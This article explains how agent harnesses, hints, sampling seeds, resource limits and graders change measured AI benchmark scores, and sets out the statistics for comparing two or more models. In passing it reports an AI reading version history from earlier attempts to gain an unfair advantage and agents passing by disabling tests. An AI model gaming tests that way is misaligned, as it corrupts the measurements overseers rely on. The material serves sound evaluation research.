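# How harnesses, hints, seeds and grading change measured AI capability

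## What a capability score measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluator assembles a set of tasks (a benchmark), has the system attempt each one, and grades every attempt by a fixed rule. Reports usually give the result as a single score for the model, such as 70% on a coding benchmark. The model here is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By itself it cannot open a file or run a command. A coding evaluation also needs other software, a computer, a time limit and a definition of success. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

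### One task from instruction to score

Harbor is a framework for running AI agents, which are models that can act through tools. It comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out at the command line. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminal-Bench tasks also include a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach.

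Suppose the instruction in one such task is to write a script that reads a server's log and reports the average response time. The task is invented, but several of the faults below come from real benchmarks.

Incomplete task instructions can cause a correct solution to fail. If the instructions don't name a folder for a script but the tests look in a particular one, a correct script saved elsewhere fails. Adding one line to the instructions would turn that failure into a success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of flaw. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, is open to the same problem because its grader runs the tests that came with the original human fix. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* warned the people who vetted those problems that the setup assumes a well-specified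 issue description.

The evaluator may then add a hint, extra information about how to solve the task. A hint level is a defined amount of this help, with level 0 meaning none. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce a series of known improvements to the training of a small language model. Level 1 was a pseudocode sketch of the improvement, level 2 a description in ordinary language and level 3 a miniature paper, and an agent could receive several of these together. For the log task, a hint might warn that some lines lack a response time and that the script should skip them. An agent whose script would have crashed on those lines now passes. Evaluators have to judge what counts as a hint and what counts as an instruction. The warning about response times is a hint because it gives away part of the solution, whereas the name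 of the output folder is an instruction that completes the specification.

The agent harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, runs any command in the reply, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts context construction, tool use, parsing, retries, summarization and stopping as harness decisions, and any of them can determine whether the model completes a task. If the model writes the right command with a misplaced bracket, one harness might return an error message and let it try again, while another might end the attempt. Terminus-2, the reference agent that ships with Harbor, by default summarizes the conversation when free space in the context falls to about 8,000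 tokens, and a summary that omits the output folder can cause the model to fail. The research group Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points.

A harness can also take over the decision that a benchmark is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes three levels of automation. At the highest level, the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in templates. At the middle level, the harness does the mechanical work and the model chooses only whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the lowest level, the model does everything, including submitting the results. The highest level hid all differences between the models tested, so a tie there was not evidence that the models were equally good.

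Inside the loop, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the serving software draws one. The temperature setting controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token, and the sampling seed is the number that starts the random choice. Depending on the seed, the agent might inspect the log first and notice the incomplete lines, or write the script straight away and miss them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents an attempt as a chain of context, model response, tool output, next response, and so on. Each link becomes input to the later ones, so a small early difference can grow into a different strategy. In the paper's data, attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens.

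Repeated attempts can differ even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation and the grouping of users' requests into batches can each change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. Setting a seed does not guarantee identical attempts either, and Epoch AI notes that some companies that serve models do not let users set one. The choice of provider can also lower a score, because some providers returned empty or cut-off responses in Epoch AI's tests, and an incomplete script will fail under any grader.

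The agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a set share of the machine's resources. The sample settings in Harbor's *Task Structure* allow one processor and 2,048 megabytes of memory. A script that loads a very large log all at once might crash under those limits but finish on a machine with more memory. Files left over from earlier attempts can also help or hurt an agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Some tasks also have random features. If the evaluator generates a new log for each attempt, for example, an environment seed is the number that fixes the log's contents.

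Harbor's sample time limits give the agent 120 seconds and the tests another 120, so an agent that would have saved its script at second 125 is stopped before it can. The evaluator must then choose how to score unfinished tasks. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) scored unfinished Terminal-Bench tasks as zero and kept all 89 tasks in the denominator. Dropping the unfinished tasks would have produced a higher percentage from the same attempts.

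Finally, a grader turns the output into a score. The grader can be a rule, a test suite, a model or a person. In Harbor, a test script checks the result and writes a reward to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Graders can reject good answers. Suppose the correct average in the log task is 96.124991 and the agent reports 96.12. Anthropic describes a grader that marked this kind of rounded answer wrong on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research. It also describes tasks from METR, an evaluation organisation, that told agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Graders can also be too lenient, for instance when an agent passes by disabling a test that it would have failed.

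The evaluation harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the model or agent on them, records what happens and grades the result. It is part of the measuring instrument, whereas the agent harness is part of the system being tested. Harbor, for example, is an evaluation harness that can launch Terminus-2, Claude Code, Codex CLI and many other agent harnesses on the same task.

Everything that the evaluator fixes for one evaluation (model, agent harness, prompt, hints, budgets, hardware and grader) makes up a configuration. A run is one pass of a configuration over the tasks, with its own chance events. The usual summary is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. If there are N tasks, and the agent solves task i in cᵢ of m runs, the estimate is

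pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / m).

With a single run, the score is the fraction of tasks solved, which Bjarnason and colleagues observe is what most papers report. For repeated attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds in cᵢ of m attempts at task i, the estimate for that task is 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k) for pass@k and C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k) for pass^k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages over tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

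### Chance error and systematic shift

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which has no consistent direction, from systematic error, which does. The steps above introduce both. Random error comes from the sampled tokens and from chance events in the environment, such as a slow network or an unfavourable simulated log. Systematic error comes from the wording of the prompt, the hints, the limits and the grader, which push every run the same way.

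The score of run r can be written as s + eᵣ, where s is the long-run average for the configuration and eᵣ is that run's luck. Averaging many runs shrinks the luck term towards zero, because good and bad luck cancel, but leaves s unchanged. Suppose an agent would solve 60 of 100 tasks on average, but a memory limit crashes its scripts on six of those. One run might score 51 and the next 58. The average of a thousand runs will be very near 54, and more runs under the same limit won't recover the six lost tasks.

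When a language model judges a chat benchmark, changing the judge's setup can also move the score more than repeating the judging does. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) held the answers fixed and found that repeating the judging unchanged moved the overall score by about one point, while a change to the judge's setup lowered it by about four.

More data can make a shifted score look more trustworthy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated evaluations with increasing numbers of test items. The usual margin of error narrowed as items were added, but the error from the choice of prompt and judge stayed the same, so the stated 95% interval contained the correct value less and less often.

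A benchmark score depends partly on chance in the choice of tasks. A benchmark's 100 tasks are usually a sample of the many its makers could have written, and some models would have scored higher on a different sample. Only adding tasks reduces this effect, because repeated runs use the same 100. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, therefore separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

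What counts as chance also depends on what the evaluator varies. If the evaluator uses one prompt throughout, the effect of its wording never cancels out. If the evaluator draws ten equivalent wordings and averages over them, that effect starts to behave like chance. Messing treats prompts this way, and counts different agent harnesses as different prompt variants. The unplanned variety of harnesses across published benchmarks does not have the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues point out that harness effects do not average to zero, so adding more benchmarks, each with its own undisclosed harness, makes it no clearer how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness.

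A change in the test setup that shifts two models' scores equally leaves the gap between them intact, but often the shifts are unequal. If one model tends to load whole files and another reads them line by line, a memory limit lowers only the first model's score. An effect that depends on the combination of model and setup is called an interaction, and it can reverse a ranking.

### Three questions for one number

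The 54 in the memory example is a correct measurement of that agent under that limit. It is an error only when someone uses it to answer a different question. People use capability scores to answer at least three questions: which model is better under equal conditions, what a model can do at its best, and how a product will perform. If an agent runs out of time on the log task at 120 seconds and a rival finishes within the same limit, the agent has fairly lost. We can't tell from that result whether it could do the task in an hour. The failure matters to a customer if the product imposes a similar limit.

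Evaluators should therefore decide the purpose of an evaluation before designing it, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises. The network, which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, says outputs should always be graded the same way for every model. Identical conditions for producing those outputs help when comparing models, but they can distort an estimate of a model's upper limit, because performance with a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

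Safety testing for dangerous capabilities requires evaluating models at the top of their abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Elicitation is the work of bringing out those abilities through better prompts, tools or settings. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so in that configuration. Elicitation can also inflate the score if the evaluator tunes the prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

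Companies base deployment decisions on such results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. If a short time limit or a clumsy harness had lowered the scores, the same model could have looked safe to release with weaker protections.

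A test of how well a product will work should use the harness customers will get, phrase requests as customers do, and include no hints that customers wouldn't supply. It may also need a different summary metric. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must work every time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. That is too strict for scores produced with the same harness, because "better with this harness" has a definite meaning, and they accept such comparisons in their own proposals. Their argument is fair in the common case, where a reader compares scores from two announcements that used different harnesses and attributes the gap to the models.

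## The statistics of comparing two scores

Suppose model A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 630 of the same 1,000, so B leads by 3 percentage points, 63% to 60%. B may be the better model, or its lead may be due to chance in which questions the benchmark included and which answers the models gave. To judge how much of the lead chance could explain, an analyst needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score or in a difference between scores.

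### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. Let sᵢ be the model's score on question i and s̄ its average over n questions. The standard error of the average is

SE = √( Var(s) / n ), where Var(s) = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1).

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error reduces to √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ). For A this gives √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points, and for B 1.53 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 57.0% to 63.0% and B's from 60.0% to 66.0%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many questions.

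The multiplier 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation gives inadequate error estimates on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model solves 20 questions out of 20, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its true success rate. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for proportions in small samples, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result.

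### The difference between two scores

If two models answered separate sets of questions, their chance errors are unrelated and the squares add:

SE(unpaired) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ).

The standard error of the difference between A's and B's scores is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −1.3 to 7.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the analyst can't rule out that the lead is luck.

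But A and B answered the same questions, and the table shows how their answers line up.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| A wrong | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

A paired comparison works with the difference on each question, dᵢ, which here is B's score minus A's. It equals +1 on the 90 questions only B solved, −1 on the 60 only A solved and 0 on the other 850. Miller's paired standard error is the one-score formula applied to these differences, √( Var(d) / n ). For right-or-wrong answers, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the variance as

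Var(d) = q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²,

where q_A and q_B are the shares of questions that only A and only B solved. That comes to 0.06 + 0.09 − 0.0009 = 0.1491, and the standard error is √(0.1491 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. The interval for B's lead is now 0.6 to 5.4 points, which excludes zero. The same answers and the same 3-point lead give a clear result in the paired analysis and an unclear one in the unpaired analysis.

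The gain comes from the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any two models,

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The unpaired formula leaves out the last term. In the example, the covariance is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.162, a correlation of 0.68, so A and B largely fail the same questions. If their successes had been unrelated, only A would have solved about 222 questions and only B about 252, and the paired standard error would have been 2.2 points, the same as the unpaired one.

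McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion with a simpler calculation. It ignores the 850 questions on which the models agree and tests whether the results on the other 150 are consistent with coin flips. A fair coin would give B about 75 of them, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur about 2% of the time. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), written for such comparisons, provides this test and another that randomly flips the sign of each question's difference.

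Separate error bars can therefore mislead. The intervals for A and B overlap, but a reader would be wrong to take that as proof of a tie. The paired test requires question-level results, because the published percentages don't show how many questions only A or only B solved. Without those results, a reader can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error is close to the standard error of a single score. This was usually true across more than 100,000 pairs of models with one answer per question. By that rule, the standard error of B's lead would be about 1.5 points, and the lead would fall just short of the 95% threshold. A and B are more alike than the rule assumes. The rule also works less well on multiple-choice benchmarks when models score near the level of guessing.

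### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate draw. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one text or translating one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the text may get all of its questions wrong together. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of questions i and j in the same group c:

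SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

When scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from the average are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

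For a comparison, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the differences dᵢ. Difficulty that both models share cancels, so clustering increases the standard error only if some passages favour one model. For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between differences within a group. If the 1,000 questions came in groups of ten and r were only 0.1, the factor would be 1.9. The paired standard error would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the interval for B's lead would include zero again.

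Repeated answers to one question form a group in the same way. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, asking it 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 rows, and the ordinary formula would shrink the standard error by a factor of about three, even though the 900 repeats add no information. Miller's solution is to average the answers to each question first, then compute the standard error across the 100 averages.

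Repeated runs of the same task are usually partly correlated. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested models on 36 editing tasks with 13 repeats of each. The correlation r between repeats of a task multiplied the variance by 1 + 12r, which ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. At the upper end, 468 pairs of results carried about as much information as 38 independent pairs, only slightly more than the number of tasks. Paraphrases of a question should not be counted as independent either. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions about a model's conduct and counted 30 independent units, not 180.

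The grouping can also be less obvious than a shared passage of text. The 84 game-programming tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026) use only 11 game worlds, and tasks set in the same world share its scripts and objects. The paper therefore recomputed its intervals by resampling whole worlds, though an error estimated from only 11 groups is itself uncertain.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

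A score's variance has two parts, and they call for different remedies. Let xᵢ be the share of attempts at question i that the model would get right in the long run. The choice of questions matters because xᵢ differs between them, and each answer adds its own luck. Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the score is

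( Var(x) + E(σᵢ²) / K ) / n,

where E(σᵢ²) is the average variance of a single answer around its question's long-run rate. For the difference between two models, the same reasoning gives

( ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K ) / n.

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true gap between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single answer from each model, averaged over questions.

| Remedy | Variance from the choice of questions | Variance from the answers |
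|---|---|---|
| More questions | Falls in proportion | Falls in proportion |
| More runs on the same questions | No change | Falls in proportion |
| Both models on the same questions | Falls if they find the same questions hard | No change |
| Both models on the same seeds | No change | Falls if their luck is positively correlated |

A model can have large data noise and no prediction noise. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them would reproduce the 2-point gap. A new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, since each model's score would typically vary by about five points from set to set.

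Miller calculates how far rerunning questions can reduce variance. If the long-run rates xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance and sampling one answer per question contributes 1/6. Sampling two answers per question cuts the total by a third and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers vary less, but it can increase the variance from the choice of questions. In the same example, a temperature of zero would turn every success rate above one half into certain success and every rate below it into certain failure. The variance from the choice of questions would triple to 1/4, the same as the previous total, and averaging repeated answers could no longer reduce it. Wang found this pattern in real data on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning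 about code. Total noise was similar at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but data noise dominated at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance because doing so can also change the average score.

In Wang's data, prediction noise was typically the larger part of the total noise in paired comparisons, so pairing and averaging work well together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring near 50% need to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if each gives one answer per problem and the comparison is unpaired. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

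Averaging over many repeats can make very small differences statistically significant, even though they may have no practical value. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has 61%. With enough repeats, the 1-point gap will be significant. But if each model answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score close to 100%.

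### The gain from sharing seeds

The algebra of shared questions also covers shared seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, studies simulations in which a seed fixes the starting conditions, the random events and the randomness of learning. Let Y_A and Y_B be the scores of two systems on a seed, and suppose each system runs on n seeds. If the two sets of seeds are separate, the variance of the difference in average scores is

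Var(independent) = ( Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) ) / n.

If both systems run on the same n seeds, the estimate is the average of n within-seed differences, and its variance is

Var(paired) = Var(Y_A − Y_B) / n = ( Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B) ) / n.

The paired variance equals the independent variance minus (2/n) times the covariance. When both systems have the same variance σ² and their scores have correlation ρ, the independent variance is 2σ²/n and the paired variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The n shared seeds then give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ) separate seeds per system. The next table shows the results for 20 seeds and a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds.

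| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference | Equivalent number of separate seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 points | 200 |
| 0 | 1.6 points | 20 |
| −0.5 | 1.9 points | 13 |

When the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, sharing seeds makes the comparison as precise as ten times as many runs without sharing. At zero correlation, sharing doesn't improve precision, and with very few seeds it widens the confidence interval a little, because the analyst estimates the error from n differences instead of 2n separate scores. With five seeds per system, the 95% interval is about a fifth wider. When the correlation is negative, seeds that help one system tend to hurt the other, and sharing them makes the comparison less precise. The analyst still needs the paired formula in that case, because the unpaired one would understate the error.

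The correlation depends on what the seed controls. If two agents share an environment seed, a harsh simulated world lowers both their scores. Sharing a sampling seed is less certain to help. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows how several models can draw their tokens using the same random numbers, which changes which outputs occur together but not each model's range of outputs. However, once two models have written different first sentences, the same random number may pick quite different words, and the theory does not guarantee that much correlation remains. Sharma warns that sharing a seed helps less when it controls different processes in the two systems, or when it does not control important sources of randomness.

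### How many questions a two-point difference needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question from each model. The number 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power.

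If two models answer each question once and disagree on 15% of them, as A and B do, the bracketed term is about 0.15. Detecting a 2-point difference then requires 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,900 questions. Without pairing, the variance is about 0.47 and each model needs about 9,300 questions. With the original 1,000 questions, a paired test has 80% power to detect a 3.4-point difference, and it would miss a true 3-point lead for B about three times in ten.

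Asking each question several times can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.15 comes from the choice of questions and 0.10 from variation in the answers. Five answers per question reduce the total to 0.07 and the requirement to about 1,400 questions, but each model must then give nearly 7,000 answers instead of 2,900. Even with unlimited answers per question, the comparison would still need about 1,000 questions. For a fixed number of answers, new questions always give at least as much precision as repeats, so repeats make sense mainly when the benchmark has no more questions or writing them is expensive.

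Agent benchmarks are often far too small to detect a 2-point difference. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, the smallest difference *OpenGameEval* can detect between the median pair of models is 9.2 points, or 18.3 points if the analyst ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares agent harnesses, calculates that 447 tasks with one run per harness can detect a difference of 5.2 points. On its set of 45 hard tasks, no difference of any size reaches 80% power. McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements in the same direction before it can reject chance, and two runs on 45 tasks often disagree on fewer than six.

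Some power calculations account only for random variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, assuming that an agent's score varies by 1.5 points from run to run. Nine runs would establish a difference in benchmark accuracy, but not in generalized accuracy.

### More than two models

A table of 13 models contains 78 pairs. If the analyst tests each pair at the 5% level, some will probably look different by luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations.

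Holm's correction brings that risk back to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest (a p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal). With 78 pairs, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one fails. That pair and all later ones count as unresolved. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 standard errors without correction and 4.26 at Holm's strictest step. For the 2-point example, this increases the number of questions needed from about 2,900 to about 6,800.

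Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all. A repeated-measures analysis of variance does this by extending the paired test to any number of models. It splits each score into an overall average, a model effect, a question effect and a remainder. In data from six small open models on 1,497 questions, the test that accounted for shared questions gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for one that ignored them. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three still did after Holm's correction. A different, equally defensible statistical model put one of those three just short of significance.

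That other model was a mixed model, which treats questions and groups of questions as random draws and can handle groups of unequal size. When Mandujano Reyes included an effect for each subject but not for each question, the mixed model lost most of the benefit of pairing. Even with both effects, it gives each subject a single effect shared by all the AI models, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from another. If some AI models are unusually good at law and others at physics, the analyst needs a further term for the combination of AI model and subject, or the estimated error will be too small. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, uses mixed models to estimate generalized accuracy and the difficulty of each question.

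Neighbours in a ranking often can't be separated statistically after correction for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were no longer significant. Chandrahas had only total scores, which required unpaired tests, and question-level data might well have separated some of those pairs. A non-significant gap doesn't show that two models are equal, because the benchmark may be too small to separate them.

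The top rank is especially unstable. *FlavourBench* (2026), a cooking benchmark, repeatedly drew half of its 534 tasks and re-ranked the models on each half. The overall order barely changed, with a typical correlation of 0.95, but the top model stayed first in only 46% of the draws.

Choosing the best of several attempts also inflates a score. The expected gain from K equally good attempts is the standard deviation of the chance error multiplied by the average maximum of K standard normal draws, which is about 2.0 when K is 27. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a developer who tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score gains about 3 points from selection alone.

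### Errors that the usual formula leaves out

The standard errors above treat the prompt and the grader as fixed. Messing asks how much larger the error becomes if the result should also hold for other reasonable prompts and judges. With P prompts and J judges, part of the variance is

σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(judge)/J,

which contains no n, so extra questions could not shrink it in Messing's simulations. The same problem appeared in real data. In an experiment on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, Messing had models judge the matches. The ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt was roughly right with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches it contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

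The May 2026 version of the paper reports that ordinary standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than the corrected ones. The current version reports that they were 53 to 70% smaller on its safety and ideology tasks, so a stated standard error of 1 point would be about 2 to 3 points after correction.

These figures come from tasks in which judges disagree about particular answers, so they do not apply to every benchmark. On MMLU, which is graded with an answer key instead of a judge, the ordinary 95% interval in the May version still contained the true score 91 to 93% of the time, which corresponds to a standard error roughly 10% too small. The figures also describe the error in a single score. When the same judge grades two models, any strictness it applies to both cancels in the difference between their scores, leaving only its tendency to favour one model over the other (an interaction).

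Messing's reanalysis of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard estimates the interaction between model and harness from 22,198 trials of 17 models under six agent harnesses. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16. Intervals can overlap even when the difference between two scores is statistically significant, but the size of the interaction supports the conclusion that these pairs are hard to separate. Its standard deviation is about 3.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for the gap between two models if the effects are independent. This uncertainty matters for judging which model is better across harnesses, but not for judging only which does better with the leaderboard's own harness.

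### What the formulas need from outside

These formulas cannot predict how strongly two models' results are correlated. The paired analysis of A and B worked because both models solved the same 540 questions, a number that can be counted only from question-level results. The gain from sharing seeds also depends on a correlation that has to be measured in each setting. Estimates of these quantities from small pilot studies can be badly wrong. With five answers to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that a direct estimate of the paired data noise was off by about 70%, because it counted random variation remaining in the five-answer averages as real differences between questions. A correction for the small number of answers removed most of the error.

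A standard error also cannot show that a setup was unfair. If a memory limit made A fail 40 questions that it would otherwise have solved, and never affected B, A would have led by a point under fair conditions. The paired analysis would still give B a 3-point lead and an interval that excludes zero.

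## Experiments with repeated runs and shared seeds

To measure how much luck affects an agent's score, researchers have to run the agent many times under the same conditions and see how far the scores spread. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The configurations combined three models, two agent harnesses and two temperature settings. The models were Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. The team wrote one harness, nano-agent, for the experiments, so none of the models had been trained with it. DeepSWE-preview did its further training in the other, R2E-Gym.

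### Ten runs of the same agent

Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but one run scored 21.4% and another 26.4%. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation across runs, both in percentage points.

| Model and harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
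|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 3 points about one time in six. A developer who runs an agent once before a change and once after it, and sees a 2-point gain, therefore has little evidence that the change helped. The gap between the best and worst runs is larger than the standard deviation, but it tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations.

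One would expect this much variation if the agent's luck on each task were independent. For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation would then be at most 2.1 points. It is lower when an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, as DeepSWE does.

On a short test, the same kind of luck changes the score much more. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 sampling seeds each on three mathematics tests. Two of the tests come from American school competitions. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, and AMC'23 has 40, so one more raises it by 2.5.

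The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure seems too high for a standard deviation and may be the range between seeds instead, because chance can produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points on 30 independent questions. In the paper's later results with ten seeds, models scoring above 25% on AIME'24 had standard deviations of roughly 3 to 9 points, which is still several times the variation on SWE-bench Verified.

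Some reported gains shrank when scores were averaged over many seeds. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. For one family of the resulting models, Open-RS, the reported gains were 10 to 15 points on tests including AIME and AMC. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the original model. Repeated runs could also confirm a gain. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model, averaged 37.0%, about three standard errors above the original, and it also led by 8 points on the following year's exam.

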